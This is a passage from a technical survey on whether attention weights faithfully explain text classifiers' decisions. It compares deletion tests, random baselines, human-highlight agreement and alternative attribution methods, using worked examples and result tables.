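A classifier trained on whole reviews was not trained on "brilliant" alone. Its confidence on that fragment, or on a review with the word removed, depends partly on chance differences between training runs. Suppose the classifiers from two runs both give the full review a probability of 0.80, but without "brilliant" one gives 0.30 and the other 0.60. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 for the first and 0.20 for the second, even if both learned the same thing about the word.

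In an extreme case described by Hase and colleagues, someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words and explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation then uses the model's output for a lone mask token. Nothing in the training data determines that output, so it depends largely on the model's starting values. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so they would be misled about where the score came from.

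To fix this, they also trained on incomplete texts, adding a second copy of each training text that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points.

Retraining also changed the explanation scores. For each SNLI text, a search tried up to about 1,000 random sets of words and kept the best. These sets gave a sufficiency of −0.015 with the standard model, meaning it was slightly more confident when given only those few words than when given the whole text, and 0.154 with the retrained model. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the same kind of search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.558 with the standard model and 0.316 with the retrained one. Much of the apparent success of these random sets therefore came from the standard model's odd behaviour on unfamiliar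 texts.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) use a similar remedy with a wider range of masking. They mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch. They then compare the model's internal vectors on the masked test texts with its vectors on randomly masked validation texts, to check whether the test texts are unusual for the model. Passing this check doesn't prove that the texts are ordinary, but failing it would show that the scores can't be trusted. The method worked for RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, and it measures the same model that someone would use.

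### Retraining after each deletion

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, dealt with unfamiliar texts differently. They masked the top 10% of words throughout the dataset, trained a new model on the masked texts, and measured its performance. They then used the new model to rank the remaining words again, and repeated the process until every word was masked.

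Ranking the words again after each round of masking matters because a text can express the same opinion more than once. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great" alone. Once "great" is masked, a retrained model can use "liked" and do just as well, so the original ranking would look wrong even though it was right. A new ranking should put "liked" near the top, so the next round of masking removes it.

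They summarise the result as the area between the performance curves for random masking and for masking by importance, divided by the largest area possible. A score of 0% means the importance measure is no better than random. For attention in a recurrent network, the scores were 66.5% on the diabetes notes, 36.5% on SNLI, 29.8% on IMDB, 15.7% on SST and 7.6% on the anaemia notes, which is barely above zero given the uncertainty. Attention was among the best measures on every dataset except SST, which contradicts much of the earlier work. They didn't score RoBERTa's attention, because there is no single way to combine its many heads into one ranking of words.

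Retraining also has faults. It tests new models instead of the one whose heat map someone wants to check, and the masks can reveal the label. If a ranking marks "bad" as important only in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews, so any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. This should be less of a problem for attention than for gradients computed for the correct label, because a classifier computes its attention weights without using the label.

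The first fault matters little for comparing Con with Add, since they are two designs and not one trained model. The classifiers are also small enough to train dozens of times. But a retrained model can learn to use words that the original ignored, so the test partly measures which words are informative in the dataset.

### Attention has no sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it. In the example, "dull" has the second-highest weight, yet deleting it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.95. A reader who saw both words shaded might guess this from their meanings, but couldn't do the same for "plot" or "but".

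Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often removing the word with the largest weight makes the model more confident in its original prediction, which they count as a violation. They averaged the results over deletion, masking and blocked attention.

With raw attention, Liu and colleagues found violations in 31% of Yelp reviews and 28% of AG News articles. One Yelp review contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified it as negative, but raw attention gave both phrases positive weights. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced violations to 2% on Yelp and 3% on AG News.

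The figure of about 30% is hard to judge because the test counts any rise in confidence and has no random baseline. A change from 0.990 to 0.991 counts as a violation, just as one from 0.60 to 0.90 does. If deleting a random word raised confidence in half of the texts, 31% would be a fairly good result. The study's text models were recurrent and convolutional networks, and its only transformers answered questions about images. Violations on Yelp and SST became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, which suggests that a one-layer classifier might do better than a deep one.

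The other measures don't reveal these errors reliably. In one of the image models, sufficiency scores were about the same whether or not the top item had the wrong sign. Averages over many words can hide a wrong word at the top. Testing only the top word misses errors further down. The heat map of "dull plot but brilliant acting" would pass that test because "brilliant" supports the prediction, even though "dull" doesn't.

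Neither of Bhardwaj and colleagues' changes helps here. In Add, the head's output can determine that the weight on "dull" is 0.21 rather than some other value, but the weight still doesn't show which way the word pushed the label.

### Comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty centre their test on a comparison with random tokens. They keep the 20% of tokens with the most attention, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction remains. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the most attended tokens do.

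They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on up to 500 texts per dataset. They removed words in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with stretches of other texts from the same dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. The table gives attention's win rates for four of the models, with deletion before the slash and replacement after it.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI |
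|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6% / 52.4% | 44.0% / 38.3% | 64.0% / 68.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 53.2% / 52.7% | 71.3% / 91.8% | 86.4% / 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 68.4% / 59.6% | 94.9% / 96.3% | 77.3% / 77.5% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 57.5% / 56.1% | 83.8% / 89.8% | 71.1% / 67.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the top words look excellent when tested by deletion but worse than random when tested by replacement, a gap of 44 points. For Qwen on the same dataset, the two methods agree. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap as a measure of the uncertainty. Large gaps were rare, and the median over the three datasets with shorter texts was 1.7 points.

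They also report that 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method did worse than random with deletion, meaning that their win rates were below 50%. Only four of the 18 used attention, and the lowest of their win rates was 44.0%. The other 14 used gradients, and only two of those were below 40%. A win rate just below 50% is weak evidence that a ranking is worse than random, because about half of all useless rankings would fall below 50% by chance. Attention is better summarized as often no better than random on short texts and usually much better on long ones.

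Long texts may score higher on this test for a reason unrelated to the quality of attention. The top 20% of a 200-word review is 40 words, while the top 20% of a 20-word review is four. Random sets of 40 words differ less from one another, relative to the whole, than random sets of four, so a small real advantage for the most attended words produces a higher win rate in the longer review.

Very short texts have the opposite problem. In the five-word review, the top 20% is one word, and about ten of the 50 random draws would be "brilliant" itself. These ties don't count as wins, so even the best possible ranking would win only about 80% of the time. The p-value is

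p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well)/(50 + 1),

which here is about 11/51 = 0.22. No ranking of such a short text could be statistically significant.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT, with 100 random sets per text. Attention was significantly better than random in 33.2% of IMDB reviews, but in no texts from SST-2, e-SNLI, BoolQ or MultiRC. These zeros are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because with 100 random sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 texts of a dataset, at least 50 would have to reach that value before any could count as significant, so the reported share could only be zero or at least 10%.

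### Agreement with human highlights

Checking whether the highlighted words match those a person would choose does not appear to be a substitute for the deletion test. Basu and Chakraborty compared this overlap with the win rate in three language models on e-SNLI, where annotators had marked the words that justify each label, and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.04.

With 351 to 493 texts per comparison, the data rule out correlations above roughly 0.14. But both quantities are noisy. The texts are short, so the top 20% is only a few words and the overlap can take only a few values. This noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero, so the true relation may be somewhat stronger.

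DeYoung and colleagues found a more striking mismatch on Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles about clinical trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, attention's agreement with the human highlights was 0.506, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. Yet deleting the most attended words had no more effect on the prediction than deleting random ones. The model's F1 was only 0.43, so it may have made little use of the evidence it attended to.

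Plausibility and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third criterion, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as deciding when to rely on a prediction.

### Equal accuracy with different explanation scores

Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that more identifiable encoders can classify as accurately as standard ones, but a study of a different architectural change suggests that equal accuracy is weak evidence about explanations. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and measured accuracy, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on eight datasets. They ranked words with LIME and Kernel SHAP rather than with attention. Both methods estimate a word's importance from the model's predictions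 on altered copies of a text.

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, TweetEval | 0 | 65.6% | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TweetEval | 4 | 65.0% | 0.300 | 0.408 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TweetEval | 12 | 63.6% | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 | 0.125 |

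Removing one layer from Llama cut comprehensiveness by three quarters, and removing three more reversed most of the drop, while accuracy hardly changed. It seems unlikely that the model stopped relying on its most important words and then started again. The scores may be unstable, perhaps because of how the model behaves on texts with words missing.

Tropeano and colleagues suggest that the scores may also have changed because the models' confidence did. Both measures are differences in confidence, so a less confident model tends to have smaller scores even if it relies on the same words. If Add were more confident than Con, its comprehensiveness could be higher for that reason alone.

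### An experiment for Con and Add

Bhardwaj and colleagues left explainability to future work, and nobody seems to have published a deletion test of Con or Add since. Researchers commonly expect unique attention weights to give better explanations. Brunner and colleagues warn that explanations based on attention may be unwarranted if the weights are not identifiable, and Naim and Asher link identifiability to faithfulness. The classifier is small, so testing this expectation takes fairly little compute.

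Unique weights could plausibly improve the scores. In a long review, nothing in training favors one of Con's interchangeable sets of weights over another, so some of the weight could end up on words that don't affect the decision. Add has no such interchangeable sets. But the effect may be small, because the same query and key matrices are used for every review, which already rules out many arbitrary choices of weights.

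An experimenter could start with IMDB reviews of at least 200 tokens, cut copies of them to 40, 60, 100 and 200 tokens, and train separate Con and Add classifiers for each length. In Con, a head's weights can be unique at 40 and 60 tokens, but have at least 35 free dimensions at 100 tokens and at least 135 at 200. In Add, they can be unique at all four lengths. If uniqueness helps, Add should beat Con mainly at 100 and 200 tokens. An equal advantage at 40 tokens would suggest that Add's extra parameters or wider values are the cause.

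The two encoders have to be compared at the same length, since win rates tend to rise with length anyway. Subtracting Add's lead on short texts from its lead on long ones would isolate the part of the lead that uniqueness might explain.

Changing the value size would make the test stricter. If each head had its own projection back to 512 entries, the heads could have values of 32, 64 or 128 entries. The weights would then be unique only in texts of up to about 33, 65 or 129 tokens, respectively. If the scores began to fall at a different length for each value size, the drop would be hard to explain by anything other than the loss of uniqueness.

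The classifiers being compared should match as closely as possible in accuracy and confidence. Con and Add were almost equally accurate on IMDB with keys of size 4, so that setting needs little adjustment. With keys of size 64, Con was much less accurate than Add, and a comparison would mean little until someone had tuned the learning rates. Training should include randomly masked reviews for all the classifiers, because they start from scratch and would otherwise learn nothing about the mask token. Using masks in the test would also keep the length of each text constant.

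Varying the key size from 1 to 64 would serve mainly as a control. Every review begins with the same start token, so the query at the first position never changes, and a head with key size 1 can produce every set of attention weights that a head with key size 64 can. If smaller keys still improved the scores, the cause would be easier training, not the uniqueness of the weights. Testing whether small keys help by ruling out alternative weights would need at least two layers.

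A classifier with uniform attention would provide a second control. Its attention doesn't rank words, so one would delete the words that Con or Add attended to and measure how much its confidence falls. If its confidence falls as much as theirs, the attended words are informative about the label for any classifier, and the score is only weak evidence of what Con or Add in particular relied on.

| Result | Most likely cause |
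|---|---|
| Add leads only in long texts, and the limit moves with the value size | Unique weights |
| Add leads equally at every length | Wider values or more parameters |
| Smaller keys score higher in both encoders | Easier training |
| The attended words matter just as much to the uniform classifier | Words that are informative for any model |
| Neither encoder beats random words | Attention doesn't pick out the decisive words |

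The number of training runs would limit how small an effect the experiment could detect. Suppose win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With ten runs of each encoder, the 95% margin of error for their difference is about 1.96 × 4 × √(2/10) = 3.5 points. Comparing the difference in long texts with the difference in short ones raises the margin to about 5 points. With only three runs of each encoder, this second margin would be about 9 points, and the experiment could miss even a fairly large benefit of unique weights.

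## Choosing what to report instead of raw attention

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who has to explain a classifier's decision must choose among methods supported by quite different evidence. Some combine the attention weights in new ways, others use deletions or gradients, and a few change the network itself. Some are designed to be faithful, and others mainly to be plausible.

### Leaving out one word at a time

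The most direct alternative is to leave out each word in turn and record how far the classifier's score falls. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mathematically analyzes attention and the explanation methods applied after training. A simplified classifier with one head and no residual connection is enough to show how attention and these methods can differ.

Let sⱼ be how strongly word j's value vector pushes towards "positive", and let the classifier's total f be the average of these scores under the attention weights aⱼ. Leaving out word j removes its term and scales up the other weights, so the total falls by

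aⱼ(sⱼ − f)/(1 − aⱼ).

Attention provides only aⱼ. In "dull plot but brilliant acting", suppose "dull" has a score of −3, "brilliant" has 3, and the other words have 0. With the attention weights from the earlier example, the total is 1.07, and any total above zero means "positive".

| Word | Attention weight | Weight times score | Fall in the total without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.21 | −0.62 | −1.06 |
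| plot, but, acting (each) | 0.08 | 0 | −0.09 |
| brilliant | 0.56 | 1.69 | 2.50 |

Without "brilliant", the total drops to −1.43 and the label changes. Without "dull", it rises to 2.13.

Leaving words out requires one extra run of the model per word, which takes little compute for a one-layer classifier but a lot for a large model with a long document. Like the earlier deletion tests, the method can also miss repeated evidence.

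When a list gives one number per word, readers may also be tempted to add the numbers up. Adding the values for "dull" and "brilliant" in the last column suggests that leaving out both words should lower the total by 1.44, to −0.37. The real total is 0, because only neutral words remain.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2025) proves that simple transformers can't behave additively, except in trivial cases such as a classifier whose output depends on the first word alone. The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "great" and "great great". Without position vectors, the copies have identical values, so the output is the same however many there are, whereas an additive model would raise the score with every copy.

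The classifier of Bhardwaj and colleagues has position vectors, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it, although Leemann and colleagues report the same mismatch in practical models that have them. The proof also concerns all texts up to some length, so additive scores may still predict small changes to one particular text quite well.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word two scores. The value is the word's effect on its own, and the importance determines, through a softmax, how much the word counts relative to the others. In the example, the values are −3, 0 and 3, and the importances are the logits 1, 0 and 2. These scores reproduce the total after any deletion. The researchers prove that data determine both scores uniquely if the model has this form. They also report that SLALOM predicts real models' behaviour better than additive methods do, or equally well with much less computation.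 However, a reader has to take in two numbers per word, and SLALOM only approximates a deep network.

### Combining attention across layers and heads

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, is meant to account for the mixing of words in deep networks. It traces the last layer's weights back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers.

Suppose a two-word text passes through two layers. In the second layer, the first position gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to the two positions. In the first layer, the two positions give the first word weights of 0.8 and 0.9. The first word's rollout weight is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87, although a heat map of the last layer would highlight the second word. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to allow for the residual connection, changes the result to 0.74.

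Rollout still ignores what the value vectors contain. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that rollout's scores for BERT had almost no correlation with the effects of leaving words out. A one-layer classifier has no other layers to multiply by, so rollout returns the raw weights, adjusted only for the residual connection.

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* searches over ways to turn attention into an importance score for each token. Each combination averages the heads, multiplies them or picks one, and combines the layers in one of the same three ways. It then takes the scores from the classification token's row or column, or from the mean or maximum of each column. BERT has 12 heads and 12 layers, which gives 14 options for each and 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 combinations in total.

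To score a combination, the method replaces each token in turn with the unknown-word token. The combination gains credit if the probability moves in the direction the token's weight implies, and loses credit otherwise. The method divides each gain or loss by the token's rank, so the top tokens count most, and then averages over the text.

On film reviews, the usual recipe of averaging everything scored 0.132, and the best recipe for each text scored 0.242. On e-SNLI, the scores were 0.246 and 0.636. Using the same score to choose and judge the recipes inflates these gains. In a fairer comparison, a single recipe chosen from an initial set of texts scored 0.137 on film reviews, which keeps almost none of the gain, and 0.453 on e-SNLI, which keeps about half. Varying the recipe from text to text also didn't always improve agreement with human highlights, which fell from 0.554 to 0.511 on cancer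 abstracts.

The search has little purpose even when it works. It requires measuring the effect of replacing each token, and ranking the tokens by their signed effects already gives the highest score the formula allows, so no combination of attention weights can beat that ranking on this test. The search took 132 seconds per film review, compared with 0.009 seconds for a fixed recipe.

### Learning the combination from examples

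Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which tokens people would mark as important. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, but not the word itself. Each of the layer's 12 heads supplies two weights, one from the classification token to the token and one from the token to the classification token.

Mihaila tested ExpNet on three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). For each test, Mihaila trained ExpNet on the other two tasks. The table gives the F1 score for agreement with human marks.

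| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Part of ExpNet's lead probably comes from how many tokens each method marked. ExpNet chose the number for each text, while the existing methods had to mark a fixed number, which was 15 on CoLA. CoLA sentences are short, so 15 tokens would often cover the whole sentence. That would explain why the 12 existing methods all scored between 0.32 and 0.36 on CoLA, below random marking. On a measure that depends only on how each method ranks the tokens, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

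Some of the training marks came from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which marked the training texts for SST-2 and CoLA. People marked the test texts. Before its test on HateXplain, ExpNet had therefore learned only from the language model's marks.

These scores measure plausibility. Mihaila argues that deletion tests are unreliable and that agreement with people is a better standard when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge suggests the opposite, because training rewards ExpNet for convincing highlights whether or not they are faithful.

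In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) use no human marks in training. They work with language models that choose among given answers without writing any text first. They split each document into units such as sentences and table rows, leave out each unit in turn, and record how far the probability of the chosen answer falls. They then fit a linear formula, with two coefficients per head, to predict these falls from the attention from the prompt's last positions to each unit.

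Once trained, the formula can explain a new decision without extra runs of the model, adding 2–7% to the usual time. Leaving out each unit in turn took 33 to 36 times as long.

Negative coefficients make up 43% to 47% of the formula's total absolute weight, so the formula subtracts the attention of many heads, which an ordinary average cannot do. Cheng and colleagues infer that some heads attend away from the evidence, but negative coefficients can also cancel attention that heads share on irrelevant text. Suppose one head gives 0.5 of its weight to the title, 0.4 to the decisive sentence and 0.1 to the rest, and another gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting half of the second head's weights from the first's leaves 0.1, 0.35 and 0.05, so the decisive sentence now ranks first. The coefficients were largest in the middle layers, so a heat map of the last layer probably leaves out much of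 the information attention can provide.

All three reported accuracy measures compare Jevidence's ranking with passages that people marked, so they don't directly test whether the ranking is faithful to the model, even though the formula learns from deletions. On 3,279 questions from seven datasets, Jevidence usually found the marked passages more often than leaving out units did, although it was trained to match the results of leaving out units. The two methods were close when removing a single marked passage changed the prediction. In the remaining cases, Jevidence found the marked passages more often, by 20 to 42 percentage points in the two models that Cheng and colleagues examined.

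Those remaining cases include questions that the model could answer without the document. No passage influenced those answers, so a faithful explanation would report that none mattered, including the one humans marked. Wrong answers raise the same problem. For one classifier with four billion parameters, the top-ranked unit matched the human marks in 90% of correct decisions and 78% of incorrect ones. A passage that supports the right answer may help someone correct an error, but it is unlikely to have caused it.

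Cheng and colleagues say they want evidence relevant to the question, not an account of what caused the model's answer. Jevidence suits a person who wants to check an answer quickly. Using it to explain the model would require removing its top-ranked units and comparing the effect with that of removing random units.

### Relevance propagation, gradients and contrasts

Relevance propagation divides the classifier's output score among the inputs of each layer, working backwards to the words. It needs only one backward pass, and the words' shares should add up to the score.

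You and colleagues show that the shares can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its numbers. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with the inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. A common rule splits relevance equally between two multiplied quantities. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they receive 12, 6 and 6. In both networks, setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0.

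The same happened with two small image classifiers. They computed the same function in different orders, but their relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Softmax prevents this particular reordering in an ordinary transformer, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in BERT.

You et al. compared two versions of relevance propagation on BERT. AttnLRP sends relevance through both the attention weights and the values. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. In the one-head example, this gives the "weight times score" column. They also tested rollout and integrated gradients, which adds up a word's gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual text.

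The deletion gap in the table is the model's average score with the least important words removed first, minus its average score with the most important words removed first. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with leaving words out (SST / IMDB) | Deletion gap (SST / IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one word | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.12 / −0.72 |
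| Rollout | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 6.75 |

You et al. conclude that relevance propagation is a poor approximation of leaving words out, and that the softmax step causes much of the error. But both versions of relevance propagation had larger deletion gaps than leaving out one word, and on IMDB their gaps were about twice as large. Long reviews usually give several reasons for the same label, so the effect of removing one word is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. A low correlation with leave-one-out scores is therefore weak evidence against a method. The correlations may also be too low for methods with signed scores, because You et al. rescale each set of scores to sum to one. If they divide by the total, a negative total would reverse every sign.

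Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compare the text with reference texts from a different class, which are training texts that score below 0.001 for the class being explained. For each token and layer, they subtract the reference's vector at the same position from the token's vector, multiply the difference by the gradient of the class score, and weight the result by attention. In their example, "It is very slow", an earlier gradient method missed "slow", while Contrast-CAT ranked it first.

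The method makes a separate map from each of 30 references per class, then removes each map's top words from the text one by one and measures how far the class probability drops. It averages only the maps whose drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean, which would be about five in 30 if the drops followed a bell curve.

Across four datasets, removing the method's top words lowered BERT's probability 1.30 times as much as removing those chosen by the best competing methods. Some of this lead comes from the filter, which keeps maps that do badly on a deletion test out of the final average. References from other classes worked best and references from the text's own class worked worst. This is better evidence that the contrast itself helps, provided that all versions went through the same filter. The filter also takes a lot of computation, since removing ten words for each of 30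 maps requires 300 runs, three times as many as leaving out each word of a 100-word review in turn.

### Building contributions that add up exactly

Another option is to design the network so that the explanation needs no approximation. In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) built a small transformer that uses the Born rule from quantum physics. Each attention weight is the squared overlap of query and key, divided by the total for the row. The other nonlinear steps also multiply or square numbers, and some then divide by a total.

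Holding all the divisors at their values for the given text makes the probability of a class a polynomial of degree at most 200 in the strengths of the words. Integrated gradients raises these strengths together from zero and credits each word with the change in probability it causes along the way. For this polynomial, 100 well-chosen points give the integral exactly, up to rounding. The contributions add up to the class probability minus about one third, the probability of each of the three classes with no information.

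"Exact" refers to that sum, and other ways of dividing the probability can be exact too. Suppose the output is a₁²a₂ and both strengths are 1. Integrated gradients credits the first word with 2/3 and the second with 1/3, while Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the words could be added, credit each with 1/2. Both divisions add up to the output of 1. Deleting a real word also changes the divisors that the calculation held fixed, so a word's exact contribution may not equal the effect of deleting it.

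Tongloy and colleagues tested deletions separately on 1,000 e-SNLI sentence pairs and compared their network with an ordinary softmax transformer of the same size.

| Network and ranking | Deleting the top token changes the answer | Deleting the five lowest changes the answer | Share of top tokens that people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born, exact contributions | 44% | 1.2% | 0.52 |
| Born, attention | 31% | 8.7% | 0.51 |
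| Born, leaving out one token | 53% | 0.5% | 0.49 |
| Softmax, attention | 34% | 5.2% | 0.54 |
| Softmax, attention times gradient | 40% | 3.6% | 0.55 |
| Softmax, leaving out one token | 55% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| Either, random order | 5–6% | 19–20% | 0.35 |

The exact contributions identified decisive tokens more often than attention did in either network. A plain gradient in the Born network did nearly as well, at 43%, so the main benefits of the exact method are that its contributions add up to the output and that it ranks unimportant tokens low more reliably.

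Human marks were a poor guide to which tokens influenced the answer. Ranking the tokens from last to first, without any model, matched 0.59 of the marks, more than any ranking in the table. But deleting the last token changed the answer in only 6–8% of pairs. This is another reason to doubt that ExpNet's scores show faithfulness.

The design loses little accuracy. The Born network scored 77.45%, the softmax transformer 76.62%, and a model that ignored word order 77.79%. Because the model that ignored word order did about as well as the other two, the test is weak evidence of how well the design handles relations between words. None of the models was pretrained, so it is also unclear whether the approach would work at the scale of BERT.

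An older idea, sparse attention, makes the weights easier to read by setting many of them to zero. Martins and Astudillo's sparsemax (2016) replaces softmax with a function that returns the non-negative weights closest to the logits that sum to one. If the five logits are 0.5, 0, 0, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives "dull" a weight of 0.25, "brilliant" 0.75 and the other words zero.

In a single layer, a word with a sparsemax weight of zero has no effect through that head, although it could still act through another head or the residual connection. Removing the word leaves all the other weights unchanged, whereas softmax would rescale them. A positive weight is much weaker evidence of an effect, since the word's value may equal the average of the rest. In later layers, a zero means only that the head takes nothing from that position, and information about the word there may still reach the head through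 other positions.

### Asking why a head attends to a word

None of these methods explains where an attention weight came from. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the logit behind the weight into named parts. It studies the language models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, partly with prompts that list objects in boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. An attention head could find the right box by the box's position in the list or by the object's name.

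To isolate one of these features, they collect query-key pairs that match on it and pairs that don't, keeping other factors as constant as possible. They multiply each query by its key to form a matrix, average the matrices within each group, and subtract one average from the other. A singular value decomposition of the difference gives the directions that carry the feature. Place in the list usually took two or three directions, and the object's name took nine or ten.

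Logits are linear in the query, so splitting the query into parts splits the logit into matching parts. Suppose a query is (2, 1, 1) and a key is (1, 3, −1), where the first axis represents place, the second represents name, and the third is the unexplained remainder. Ignoring the division by √d_k, place contributes 2, name contributes 3, and the remainder contributes −1, so the logit is 4.

Lee and colleagues tested the directions by exchanging these components between the keys of two boxes. Exchanging one feature moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging components along random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the named components control the attention weights. However, someone has to guess the features in advance, and the experiment doesn't test how the weights affect a label.

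Small keys could make this kind of explanation harder. In toy heads with 8 or 16 key entries, the method recovered two features correctly when there was room for both, but otherwise the head represented them in overlapping directions. A head with one-entry keys has only one direction, so a single number combines every reason for attending to a word. This may not matter much in the one-layer classifier, since one can print each head's list of word scores.

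### Comparing the options

For a small classifier, leaving out one word at a time is a strong choice. A 200-word review takes 201 runs of a one-layer network, and the result has a sign and a clear meaning. If a review repeats its opinion, an analyst can also leave out whole sentences or pairs of words. For a large model, relevance propagation through the values takes one backward pass, and an analyst can check a sample of the results against random deletions. Jevidence is a good choice for showing readers where to verify an answer, as long as the highlights aren't labeled as the model's reasons.

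The last column of the table is based mostly on agreement with human highlights, a weak substitute for testing whether people understand the model better.

| Option | Unique | Faithful under test | Understandable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out words | Yes, for a given way of removing them | Yes for single words, but misses repeated evidence | Signed effects that don't add up |
| SLALOM | Yes, if the model has that form | Predicts deletions better than additive scores | Two numbers per word |
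| Rollout | Only if the attention weights are | Weak | Worse than random marks on SST-2 |
| Best attention recipe for each text | Depends on the selection score | Good, but the same test selects it | Mixed agreement with human marks |
| ExpNet | Depends on the training marks | No deletion test | Best agreement on three tasks |
| Jevidence | Depends on the training questions | Learns from deletions, but its test is human marks | Top passage usually matches human marks |
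| Relevance propagation | Can depend on the order of multiplication | Large deletion gaps | Signed scores |
| Contrast-CAT | Depends on the reference texts | Strong, helped by its deletion filter | Signed scores, with few examples |
| Born-rule contributions | Exact sum, but other divisions exist | Better than attention, worse than leaving out words | Signed shares of a probability |
| Sparse attention | Not guaranteed | Zeros are reliable in one layer | Short list of words |
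| Query-key decomposition | Depends on the chosen features | Controls attention, with no test on labels | Named reasons for a weight |
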